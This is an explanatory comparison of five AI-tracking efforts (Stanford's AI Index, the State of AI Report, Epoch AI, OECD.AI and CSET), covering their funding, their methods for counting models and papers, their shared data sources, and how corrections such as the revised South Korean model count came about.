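# The Stanford AI Index compared with the State of AI Report, Epoch AI, OECD.AI and CSET

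## Who makes the five trackers, and for whom

Several organisations regularly track how many important artificial intelligence (AI) models companies release, how those models score on standard tests, how much money investors put into the field, and what governments do about it. The best known of these trackers is the AI Index, an annual report of more than 400 pages from Stanford University. Four others cover many of the same topics. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report every autumn. The research group Epoch AI keeps public databases of AI models and the hardware behind them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the OECD.AI Policy Observatory website. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) offers a set of data tools.

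Journalists, officials and companies quote figures from all five trackers, often secondhand and without asking where the figures came from. The trackers' makers write for different readers and have different funders.

### Origins, form and readers

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary endowed in 2014. AI100 reports only every few years, and its organisers wanted figures more often. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, conceived an index to supply them and assembled a steering committee. At the launch in November 2017, Shoham complained that people discussing AI were "flying blind", and the university compared the index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500 (Stanford News, *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, 2017). The first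 edition tracked at least 18 measures, including published papers, course enrolments, start-ups and job openings. Shoham admitted that it was still very centred on the United States.

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), founded in 2019, now publishes the Index. The ninth edition came out on 13 April 2026, the date of Lynch's summary for HAI, *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Its nine chapters range from research and development to public opinion and include, for the first time, separate chapters on science and medicine. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists a small staff of an editor-in-chief, a research manager, three affiliated researchers and two students. Much of the remaining work comes from the steering committee and dozens of outside contributors.

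HAI says the report is for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. It puts the raw data and charts on a public drive and runs a companion website, the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, for comparing 36 countries. The report itself has a Creative Commons "no derivatives" licence, so anyone may copy and share it with credit, but publishing a translation or adaptation requires Stanford's permission.

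The State of AI Report is a much more personal product, written by the investor Nathan Benaich. He has a doctorate in cancer research and computational biology, has invested in AI companies since 2013, and founded Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that puts between $500,000 and $10 million into young AI companies in Europe and the United States. The report began in 2018 as a free slide deck. The reference page *State of AI Report* lists Ian Hogarth, a fellow investor who later chaired the British government's AI Safety Institute, as co-author until 2022. Benaich has been the sole named author since then. The ninth edition appeared on 8 October 2026.

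Air Street Capital writes the *State of AI Report* for practitioners, policymakers and the public. Its index page lists the report at 156 pages for 2018, 114 for 2022 and 313 for 2025. The licence is looser than Stanford's, and anyone may reuse and adapt the slides, even commercially, with attribution. For the 2026 edition, the firm advertised for a remote assistant to help with research, charts, fact-checking and peer review, for about 30 days' work at up to $3,000. The report also includes a survey of AI practitioners and a page of forecasts that Benaich grades a year later.

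Epoch AI is a nonprofit research group, founded in 2022, that maintains databases of AI models, chips and data centres and adds to them continuously instead of publishing an annual edition. Many of its figures are estimates of quantities that companies do not disclose, especially training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch also builds and runs its own tests. It aims to improve understanding of AI among specialists and the public, and it lets anyone reuse its data with credit. Readers who quote its figures should note the date they visited the page, since a total may be different a month later.

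OECD.AI is a website made by governments and intended largely for them. The OECD launched it in 2020 to support its AI Principles, a set of recommendations for trustworthy AI that more than 50 countries have endorsed. The site has dashboards of each country's AI policies, charts of investment and research output, a catalogue of tools for making AI systems trustworthy, and a monitor of AI incidents. The OECD lists policymakers first among the intended users, ahead of researchers, businesses and civil society.

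In 2024 the OECD combined its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a separate initiative of national governments, under the GPAI name. The OECD reserves all rights in its site's footer, so readers should check the terms before republishing material. It has also announced a forthcoming "AI Index", unrelated to Stanford's, which will be a composite measure of trustworthy AI in different countries.

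CSET is a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. The university set it up in 2019 to give policymakers evidence about the security implications of new technologies, and AI has been its main subject from the start. It publishes its data through the Emerging Technology Observatory, a set of free web tools. The Map of Science groups research papers by subject. The Country Activity Tracker compares nations by their AI papers, patents and investment, and a similar tool compares companies. AGORA collects AI laws and policies. Like Epoch, CSET has no yearly edition, and it updates each tool on a separate schedule. Its main audience is the American policy community, though researchers and reporters also use the tools.

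### Money and independence

HAI, Benaich and Epoch AI all describe their work as independent. The word covers a different arrangement each time.

HAI makes the claim most insistently. In the introduction to the 2026 edition, it warns that organisations "with a stake in the technology's success" produce much of the data on AI, and offers the Index as a neutral alternative. Yet such companies have supported the Index from the beginning. Google, Microsoft and Toutiao, a Chinese news app, helped AI100 pay for the first edition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2024) lists Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, the foundation Open Philanthropy and the data company Quid as supporting partners. An unofficial wiki, Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), names the same five for 2026 and adds the Indian technology company Infosys.

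HAI's 2024 list names its partners but gives no amounts, so it is hard to judge how important each partner is. One sum is public, a small grant of $78,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended in September 2021, according to its grant page *Stanford University — AI Index*.

Two of the partners, OpenAI and Google, are also companies that the Index measures. They lead the 2026 edition's count of notable models, those that pass a threshold of importance, with 20 and 14 in 2025. Epoch AI, not Stanford, decides which models qualify, which reduces the concern, and there is no sign that a partner has ever changed a figure. Still, "independent" here can only mean that Stanford keeps editorial control, because some of the money comes from companies with an interest in the result.

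The steering committee raises a similar question. In the 2026 edition five of its 18 members have a company beside their names:

- Jack Clark, "Anthropic, OECD"
- James Manyika, Google and the University of Oxford
- Juan Carlos Niebles, Stanford and Salesforce
- Yoav Shoham, Stanford and AI21 Labs
- Terah Lyons, JPMorgan Chase

Four of those companies build AI models. The report's recommended citation lists all 18 members as authors, but the acknowledgements credit them with different work. Niebles and Shoham are listed as contributors to the technical performance chapter, where the Index compares companies' models, and Manyika is listed under the economy and science chapters. Clark and Lyons are not listed under any chapter. The balance has recently moved away from industry. Of the six people whose appointment Stanford HAI (2026) announced in January, five hold posts at universities and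 one at the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

Some overlap of this kind is hard to avoid, because the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that make them, and a committee without any of these people would probably miss things. HAI does at least publish the members' affiliations.

Benaich makes the narrower claim that no AI vendor or lab sponsors the State of AI Report, and contrasts it with the many industry reports that vendors do pay for. But the report's publisher owns stakes in AI companies, including some that the report covers. In the introductory essay to *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) argues that robotics is nearing a breakthrough and names Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey as investments that inform this view. The next paragraphs describe new systems from Wayve and Odyssey, and the Odyssey results come from the company's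 own experiments. In a passage on biology, Benaich calls Profluent, a protein-design firm, "my portfolio company".

The disclosure appears in the running text, close to the claims it concerns. According to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review of the 2025 edition from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Benaich acknowledged conflicts of interest that year without specifying them. If that is right, the newer disclosure is an improvement. Disclosure does not rule out bias in the choice of material, because a 300-slide deck leaves out far more than it includes, and an investor naturally knows the firms in the portfolio better than their rivals. The prominence of a portfolio company in the deck therefore deserves less weight than a figure that Benaich takes from a named outside source.

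Epoch AI is funded mainly by donations. It is more open about its funders than most research groups of its kind, and more dependent on a single donor. Its *Funders* page lists gifts of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, heads the list with five grants between March 2025 and October 2026 that total about $34.6 million. The latest, for general support, was $22.7 million.

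Epoch has not always been so open about paid work. In late 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) of very hard mathematics questions that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. In December OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved 25.2% of them, when the previous best was 2.0%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but this became widely known only in January 2025, through a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. By 21 January *Fortune* was covering the affair in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

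The Decoder's article *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a LessWrong post saying that the mathematicians did not know of OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement, and that most believed only Epoch would use their problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that the group had made mistakes. In its formal reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI said that it had approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI. It also said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions, and could see the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50.

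The holdout matters because a developer that has seen the answers could, deliberately or by accident, train a model on them. Epoch can use the 50 unseen questions to check whether a model does suspiciously worse on new material, though so small a set would reveal only a large gap. OpenAI had also given a verbal assurance about how it would use the problems, but a commenter under the LessWrong post pointed out that breaking a written promise would have carried more legal risk. None of this proves that OpenAI trained on the questions. The lasting complaint was about disclosure, because people who took the o3 score as an independent result did not know that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark. The episode is a good reason to ask who paid for any benchmark, but it gives little reason to distrust Epoch's databases of models and chips, which were not part of the dispute.

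Open Philanthropy also provided CSET's founding grant of $55 million in 2019. The foundation has therefore funded three of the five trackers, as the chief donor to Epoch, the founding donor of CSET and a minor partner of the AI Index. It is not a neutral party, since it filed its AI Index grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", a cause it has promoted for years. This need not bias any number, but it may well influence which numbers the trackers collect. Epoch, CSET and Stanford are thus not wholly separate institutions, which matters when their findings agree.

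Member governments fund the OECD, which presents OECD.AI as a way to promote a particular kind of AI policy, with supporting evidence. Diplomatic pressure is more of a concern here than commercial pressure, because most of the governments whose policies appear on the dashboards also pay for the site.

Clark is the clearest example of one person serving several trackers. In 2017 Clark sat on the first AI Index committee as an employee of OpenAI, and now sits on the committee as a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models the Index ranks. The "OECD" in the committee list probably refers to advisory work, since the OECD uses outside experts to guide its tools and staff its expert groups. Clark has also held a non-resident fellowship at CSET.

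| Tracker | Publisher | Form | Frequency | Main readers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Stanford HAI | Report of 400+ pages, public data | Yearly, April in 2026 | Policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists, public | Philanthropy and partners, including Google and OpenAI |
| State of AI Report | Air Street Capital | Slide deck | Yearly, usually October | Practitioners, policymakers, public | Air Street Capital; no AI vendor or lab as sponsor |
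| Epoch AI | Epoch AI, a nonprofit | Databases, estimates, benchmarks | Continuous | Specialists and public | Donations, chiefly Coefficient Giving; some commissioned work |
| OECD.AI | OECD | Website with dashboards | Continuous | Policymakers first | Member governments |
| CSET | Georgetown University | Web tools and datasets | Varies by tool | US policy community | Philanthropy; founding grant from Open Philanthropy |

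## How each tracker produces its figures

### The AI Index

The Stanford team collects little raw data itself. Stanford HAI thanks seven organisations for supplying figures for the 2026 edition: Epoch AI, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid, GitHub (a code-sharing site), Lightcast (which analyses job advertisements) and Zeki (which tracks technical talent). The team selects from this material, draws the charts and writes the commentary. It does more of the work itself for research papers and patents, where it starts from large catalogues and decides which entries concern AI.

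The AI Index gets its data on papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers, authors and institutions. According to the research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the team then runs the papers' titles and abstracts through the CSO Classifier, which sorts computer science papers using a map of about 15,000 topics and 166,000 links between them.

The classifier has three modules. The syntactic module looks for topic names in the text. *The Evolution of IJHCS and CHI* (2019), which used an earlier version of the classifier to study research on human-computer interaction, describes how the program cuts the text into short runs of words and measures how closely the spelling of each run matches a topic's name. The semantic module then infers related topics that the text may not name, using a numerical representation of words in which similar words lie close together.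 The post-processing module discards topics that do not fit with the rest and adds broader ones, so that a paper on neural networks can also count as machine learning.

Next the team assigns the paper to countries. OpenAlex lists the countries of the authors' institutions, and each country gets one full count. If two of the three authors work in the United States and one in China, each country still gets one count.

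The count's biggest weakness is missing addresses. In 2024 the "unknown" category made up 39.3% of the total, after a jump that, according to the chapter, probably came from changes in the catalogue's records. The United States had 7.3% of the total, but about 12% of the papers with a known country. The count also covers only English-language computer science papers, about 258,000 in 2024. For AI papers in chemistry, medicine and other sciences, the Index instead searches a different catalogue, Web of Science, for seven terms such as "deep learning", so the two counts can't be meaningfully added or compared.

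Patent figures come from the European Patent Office's PATSTAT Global database. The main chart counts granted patents, not applications, and shows 131,121 for 2024. Patents and papers take so long to reach the databases that the figures for both end in 2024, though the report was published in April 2026.

A report assembled from so many parts also contains errors. The research chapter says that a year's use of OpenAI's GPT-4o may take more water than 12 million people drink in a year, but the summary at the front says 1.2 million. The summary is right, because the chart gives 1.3 million kilolitres for the drinking water, which is about three litres a day for each of 1.2 million people. Important figures in the text are worth checking against the charts.

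### Epoch AI

Epoch's staff choose the models in their database by hand and estimate much of what developers leave out. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the page that sets out the rules, requires reliable evidence that a model exists, that it learns, and that someone actually trained it. A model in the database becomes a notable model if it meets any one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher
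- more than one million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, usually on a recognised benchmark
- equivalent historical significance
- at least equal importance on other grounds, at the discretion of Epoch's staff

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, a paper in a reputable peer-reviewed venue, or ten submissions from at least three research groups. Staff can also accept other convincing evidence. For example, they judged the weather model GraphCast to be state of the art based on comparisons on a weather database, although no standalone benchmark existed.

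The cost test becomes stricter as budgets grow. Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, the threshold is 1% of that model's cost. A $2 million model would pass when the highest cost was $150 million but fail when it was $300 million.

Epoch AI has also raised the citation threshold. An older description, which survives as a copy on another website, set it at 1,000 citations and did not include a cost test. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, whose last entry dates from July 2025, does not record the change. Readers comparing notable models across several years therefore need to know which rules applied.

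Epoch AI's staff find candidate models by following the news, announcements from the main labs, and benchmark results. They try to add the most prominent models within days, but lesser-known ones can take months. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, and worse for specialised fields such as audio. Epoch AI's *Records* lists 3,731 models, of which 1,128 meet a notability criterion. Only 1,429 of the listed models have a figure for training compute, and 225 have one for cost.

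When a developer does not publish its training compute, Epoch AI estimates it in one of three ways. The first multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed they actually achieve. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts utilisation at 30–50% for typical large training runs.

The second method counts the operations from the model's design. For a standard "dense" language model, which uses all its parameters (adjustable numbers) on every piece of text, the formula is:

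training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The model uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more per parameter to calculate how to adjust its parameters. If the developer trains on the same data several times, every pass counts. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, Epoch counts only that fraction.

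Meta published enough about its model Llama 2-70B for Epoch to try both methods:

- Hardware: 1,720,320 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 311.84 trillion operations per second × 40% utilisation = 7.7 × 10²³ operations
- Counting: 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

The results differ by only about 9%. Epoch labels the entry "Confident", which means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate. For the higher estimate, the range is 2.8 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁴. The label is conservative here because it also covers models with less complete documentation.

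Other labels allow much more error. "Likely" means within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31, so the top of a speculative range is almost a thousand times the bottom. Epoch labels GPT-4 "Speculative" because it had to rely on secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time. A chart that shows GPT-4 and Llama 2 as identical dots hides this difference in precision.

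Epoch uses the third method for models whose developers disclose very little. It takes models with known training compute, plots their benchmark scores against that compute, and fits a curve for each benchmark. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute the undisclosed models probably needed to reach their scores. The estimate will be too high if a developer has found a more efficient way to train, because its model will score like one that used more compute. Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because that would be circular.

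### OECD.AI

Most of the charts on OECD.AI use data from outside sources. Data on papers come from OpenAlex and from Scopus, a catalogue owned by the publisher Elsevier. LinkedIn supplies data on jobs and skills, Preqin on investment, Event Registry on news, Studyportals on university courses, GitHub on software, and Google Trends on web searches. Data on developers and the knowledge they exchange come from Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum.

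For AI models, OECD.AI uses data from the sharing platform Hugging Face, price and performance data from AIKoD and Artificial Analysis, and usage data from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models. Oxford Innovation supplies the figures on computing power. The OECD also adjusts some charts for population or gross domestic product.

Each data feed covers only its own users or subjects. Stanford HAI cautions, for example, that GitHub data misses Chinese developers who use domestic sites such as Gitee. The same gap affects any OECD.AI chart that uses GitHub data.

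Governments themselves supply much of the OECD's database of national policies. Since 2019 the OECD has asked officials known as national contact points to fill in an online survey. *Guidance to National Contact Points contributing to the OECD database*, last updated in 2023, tells them to classify each initiative under at least one of 25 policy instruments, such as a national strategy or an emerging regulation. An initiative on quantum computing qualifies if it mentions AI. The contact points can also correct earlier entries for their country.

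The Policy Navigator has since replaced the original database. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* reports that it contains more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions and international organisations. OECD analysts now add and update entries alongside the contact points, and *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) shows which of them made each change and when.

The database is useful for finding and reading about policies, but it is a poor measure of how active a government is. A country looks more active if an official enters ten small programmes separately than if the official enters a single large strategy.

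### CSET

CSET draws its research figures from the Merged Academic Corpus, which contains more than 280 million scholarly articles. CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* describes an earlier version, which combined six databases: Web of Science, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, the Lens, the preprint site arXiv, and Papers With Code. The same paper often appears in several of these, so CSET compares details such as digital identifiers and citations to find and merge duplicates. The current version uses five source platforms, according to the *Documentation* from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO).

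CSET uses a classifier trained on arXiv papers to decide which papers concern AI. Researchers who post a paper on arXiv choose subject tags for it, such as machine learning or computer vision. CSET trained the classifier to recognize the text that usually goes with each tag, then applied it to papers from elsewhere. A paper counts as AI if it resembles those that researchers file under AI-related subjects on arXiv. CSET therefore does not need to write its own definition of AI, and the definition it uses can change as researchers use the tags differently.

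In CSET's tests, the models for individual AI-related subjects had F1 scores between 0.59 and 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrongly included and wrongly omitted papers. A broader model covering all arXiv subjects was correct in 83% of the labels it assigned (its precision) and found 85% of the labels it should have found (its recall). The lowest F1 score is weak enough that a count for a single subfield deserves more caution than the total for AI. The tests are also less informative about fields whose researchers rarely use arXiv.

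CSET's *Identifying AI Research* compares the classifier with searching for keywords, using general fields of study, and selecting clusters of related papers. Licences prevent CSET from publishing the merged collection, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole procedure, but they can download CSET's subject labels for papers in OpenAlex. ETO's *Documentation* for this "overlay" links to the data and the code.

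### The State of AI Report

The State of AI Report has no fixed set of measures. Benaich describes much of the work as deciding what deserves attention, checking the evidence, and debating it with researchers and people who build AI. Outside reviewers also comment on the material. The lack of fixed measures lets the report respond quickly to events, but the choice of charts reflects one editor's judgement, and a topic can disappear from one year to the next even if it is still as important.

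The report produces two sets of figures of its own, a survey and a record of forecasts. The survey began in 2025 with more than 1,200 respondents, of whom 95% used AI at work or at home, according to Benaich. Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI* puts the number of respondents at 1,183 and reports that more than 90% were highly educated professionals and 76% paid for an AI service themselves.

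The respondents chose to answer a survey about AI, and people who already use AI are more likely to do that. *The State of AI Report 2025*, a post on Philipp Dubach's blog, calls the results "heavily skewed" for this reason. A larger sample would not correct the bias. The margin of error on the 95% would be little more than one percentage point if the respondents were a random sample of professionals, but that calculation does not apply to volunteers. The survey is useful for learning how enthusiasts use AI, but provides almost no evidence of how common such use is. Outlook Business' headline wrongly applies the 95% to working professionals in general.

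The forecasts are easier to check. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the State of AI Report (2026) states that its own authors grade them. A forecast graded "partial" was right in direction but missed a specific condition, and it counts as half correct in the looser of two success rates.

| Forecasts made in | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | With half credit |
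|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | 59 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 53% | 59% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The reasons for each grade are public, and some of the grades look generous. One forecast from 2021 was that small image-recognition models would match the best existing result with a tenth of the parameters. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) scores it as a hit because a model "almost matched" the result, with about a fifth of the parameters.

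Another forecast, from 2023, was that a large AI company would acquire a chip company. According to a note, the 2024 edition broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", and the forecast then counted as a hit, although under the report's grading rules the original wording never changes. A third forecast, about an investigation into a media company, was graded partial with the explanation "Not yet, but there's still time."

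Changing all three to misses would lower the overall success rate, counting half credit, from 57% to about 54%, so the doubtful grades have little effect on the record. The bigger problem is that the forecasts don't include probabilities. Some are long shots and others are fairly safe, so a 57% success rate could be impressive or poor depending on the mix.

### Composite country scores

Stanford and the OECD also combine many measures into country scores. Stanford's tool uses 42 indicators, according to *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024). It also offers three narrower indices, one for innovation, one for economic competitiveness, and one for policy, governance and public engagement. Users can compare countries in absolute terms or per person, and smaller countries such as Singapore do better per person.

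A country's rank on a composite score can depend on each indicator's weight, or how much it contributes to the total. If country A scores 90 for research and 30 for investment, and country B scores 50 and 65, A leads by an average of 60 to 57.5 when the weights are equal. If investment counts double, B leads by 60 to 50. Readers should therefore look at the separate scores before drawing conclusions from a country's rank.

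The OECD's index, long announced as forthcoming, is now available. *The OECD.AI Index (technical paper)* (2026) appeared on 19 February 2026. The index measures how far countries have carried out the OECD's recommendations to governments on trustworthy AI, which OECD groups into five areas:

- investment in AI research and development
- an inclusive environment in which AI can develop
- governance and policy
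- people's skills and preparation for changes in the labour market
- international cooperation

The OECD's index uses 28 indicators, according to the foreword to its technical paper (OECD, 2026). The OECD first converts them to a common scale and fills gaps in the data with estimates, then weights and combines the results. A country's score may therefore be based partly on estimates.

So far the index covers only OECD members, which leaves out China and India. According to the *OECD.AI Index* website, the index does not rank countries or measure their overall readiness for AI. The OECD plans to update it every year and warns that the indicators may change between editions, so a country's score can rise or fall without any change in its policies.

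## Which trackers depend on the others' data

The five trackers are not fully independent sources of evidence. Epoch AI supplies data to both the AI Index and the State of AI Report, CSET used to supply the AI Index, and several trackers use the same outside sources. Similar figures from two trackers may therefore have the same origin, which is worth checking before treating one as confirmation of the other.

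### What Epoch AI supplies

The AI Index relies on Epoch's data throughout its research and development chapter. Stanford HAI credits Epoch for the 2026 edition's charts of notable models, training compute, chip performance, worldwide computing capacity and data-centre power.

Epoch's figures for computing capacity and power both depend on its estimates of chip sales, so if those estimates are wrong, both figures probably are too. Epoch infers capacity from chip makers' revenue, financial disclosures and analysts' reports. For power, it adds up the rated power of the leading AI chips sold, about 11.8 gigawatts by the end of 2025, and multiplies by roughly 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment, which gives 29.6 gigawatts.

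Epoch's contribution to a figure is not always obvious. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) put the computing cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It called these "AI Index estimates", but Epoch's team had analysed the training times and hardware behind them, so similar figures on Epoch's website would not independently confirm them.

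Benaich uses Epoch for two claims in the introduction to the State of AI Report 2026. The first is that reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks has become 47% cheaper each quarter since 2023. After one quarter the price is 53% of what it was, so the fall over four quarters is:

1 ÷ 0.53⁴ = 1 ÷ 0.079 ≈ 12.7

The same performance thus becomes about 13 times cheaper each year. The second claim is that AI has solved nine open mathematics problems, four on its own and five with people. That number covers only the problems in Epoch's collection.

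### Shared outside sources

OECD.AI does not list Epoch as a source, but it shares several other sources with the AI Index. One of these, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also appears in the State of AI Report.

| Source | AI Index 2026 | State of AI Report 2026 (introduction) | OECD.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Models, training compute, chips, capacity, power | Falling prices, solved mathematics problems | Not listed |
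| Artificial Analysis | Benchmark scores | Ranking of leading models | Prices and performance |
| OpenAlex | Papers | – | Papers |
| GitHub | Software projects | – | Software projects |
| LinkedIn | Labour market | – | Jobs and skills |
| Hugging Face | Uploads and downloads | – | Models and datasets |

A gap in the OpenAlex catalogue, which CSET has also used, can affect all three trackers. Their totals can still differ, because each tracker decides for itself which papers concern AI.

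The other trackers seem to use little data from the AI Index. Epoch and OECD.AI do not list it among their sources, it is not among the catalogues behind CSET's paper counts, and Benaich's introduction does not cite it. Stanford does send back corrections. In its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), Stanford HAI asked readers to report models missing from Epoch's data and promised to work with Epoch on covering more countries.

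### CSET's former role

CSET was once a major supplier of data to the AI Index. The 2023 edition used CSET's data on papers, and the 2024 edition used its data on papers and patents. The Stanford team switched to its present sources, OpenAlex and PATSTAT, in 2025.

The switch makes the older and newer figures hard to compare. CSET's data gave about 242,000 AI papers for 2022, in English and Chinese. The 2025 edition gives almost the same number for 2023, but it counts only English-language computer science papers. It also reports growth of 19.7% over 2022, which implies about 203,000 papers that year, 16% fewer than in CSET's data. A reader who took one number from each edition would wrongly conclude that AI research had stopped growing.

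For patents, the error is in the opposite direction and overstates growth. The earlier edition, which used CSET's data, reported 62,264 patents granted in 2022. Stanford HAI gives 122,511 for 2023, so anyone comparing the two editions would think that patents had nearly doubled in a year. But it also reports growth of 29.6% for 2023, which implies about 94,500 patents in 2022. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'* (2025) compares South Korea's 17.27 patents per 100,000 people with the earlier edition's 10.26 without mentioning the change of source.

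CSET appears to supply little or nothing to the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI does not name CSET among the organisations it thanks for data. An unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki lists CSET as a data partner but does not specify what it provided. The summary also swaps the American and Chinese model counts at one point, so it is weak evidence.

### The South Korean correction

South Korea's dispute with the AI Index began with the 2024 edition. No South Korean model appeared in that edition's chart of notable models for 2023 or its chart of foundation models (large models suited to many tasks). The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford AI Index 2024 Report* (2024) reported that the country had developed no foundation models that year. In *Where is our AI command center?*, Kim, a professor at the Korean university KAIST, noted that the science ministry and some experts questioned the data.

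The AI Index took its data on foundation models from Ecosystem Graphs, a separate Stanford database that, according to a footnote in the edition, might miss models from South Korea and China. Its data on notable models came from Epoch. The chart of notable models showed only ten countries, the lowest of which had two models, so a country with one model might have been left off.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, published on 13 April, used a 12 February snapshot of Epoch AI's database to count models. It included five South Korean models, up from one in the 2025 edition, LG AI Research's EXAONE 3.5. The Korea Times' *Korea ranks 3rd globally in key AI models* (2026) reported that this put the country third, behind the United States with 50 and China with 30.

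The ministry believed that the list still had omissions and asked Stanford to check. On 23 April it announced that the count would rise to eight, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026). DigitalToday (2026) gives the models as:

- K-EXAONE, EXAONE 4.0 (32B), EXAONE Path 2.0 and EXAONE Deep (32B), from LG AI Research
- Solar Open 100B, from Upstage
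- VARCO, from NC AI
- A.X K1, from SK Telecom
- HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Sync, from Naver Cloud

LG AI Research has four models in both versions of the 2026 edition, so the three additions probably came from the other companies.

Five of the eight models came from a government programme, so the ministry had an interest in the result. It presented the correction as international recognition of the models' performance. That overstates what the correction shows, because a model can meet Epoch's criteria for other reasons, such as its training cost or number of users.

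Stanford's revised report uses a snapshot from 22 April, the day before the ministry's announcement. The counts for other countries had changed too:

| Notable models released in 2025 | 12 February | 22 April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 | +9 |
| China | 30 | 35 | +5 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 | +3 |
| Other countries and territories shown | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Sum of the rows above | 89 | 107 | +18 |
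| Total number of models | 95 | 102 | +7 |

The country counts rose by 18, but the total rose by only seven, partly because Stanford HAI assigns models to countries the same way it assigns papers. A model by American and Chinese researchers adds one to each country's count but only one to the total.

This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since seven new models would have to average more than two countries each. The American count alone rose by nine, and each new model can add at most one to it, so at least two of those nine must already have been in the February total unless Epoch also removed some models. A likely explanation is that Epoch's staff filled in missing countries for models they had already listed. This is an inference from the totals, but it fits the February figures, in which the counts for the countries shown add up to six fewer than the total.

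South Korea's count rose by 60%, the largest relative gain, compared with 18% for the United States and 17% for China. The South Korean government had checked the list and complained. Countries whose governments do not check may have gaps that nobody has reported.

The Stanford team updated the charts but not all of the commentary. The revised text still says that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. A chart of models by type of access supported this in the first version, with 98 models for 2024 and 95 for 2025, but the revised chart shows 98 for 2024 and 102 for 2025.

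Stanford HAI cautions that Epoch has not classified every model by access type, so the chart's totals may not match others in the chapter. The 2025 total does match the revised chart of models by sector, which also adds up to 102. The 2024 total is less certain, but the revised figures do not support the claim of a fall.

### Late additions and the newest year

Epoch AI keeps adding models from past years, including lesser-known ones that its staff find during periodic reviews of the literature. The most recent year is therefore usually the least complete, as the totals in successive editions of the AI Index show:

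| Year of release | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89 | 105 | 119 |
| 2024 | – | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | – | 102 |

The 2025 AI Index used a snapshot from 17 March 2025 and counted 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. In that snapshot, the total number of models appeared to have dropped by 42%, from 105 to 61. Stanford HAI suggested that larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of finding new approaches might be responsible. About a year later, the total for 2024 has risen by 61%, to 98. The drop is now only 18%, from 119 to 98, so much of the apparent drop was due to missing data.

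The first counts published for each year are fairer to compare, because Epoch had a similar amount of time to find models for each one. Those counts are 89 for 2023, 61 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, which suggests a strong recovery in 2025 instead of a continued decline. The comparison is still rough, because Epoch has changed its criteria and may have become faster at finding models.

Counts for older years can also fall between editions. The 2025 edition showed 51 models for 2018, but the 2026 edition shows 37. Epoch's higher citation threshold may be the cause, since it would remove older models that had qualified only through citations.

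Stanford HAI acknowledges much of this in the AI Index's footnotes. It gives the date of the snapshot, describes Epoch's list as a manual selection and not a census, and warns that totals "might not exactly match" those of the previous year, which understates a change from 61 to 98. In a more useful footnote in the 2025 edition, it explains that the zero for universities in 2024 means only that Epoch has not identified any notable models from them. The same is true of a zero for a country.

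### When agreement counts as confirmation

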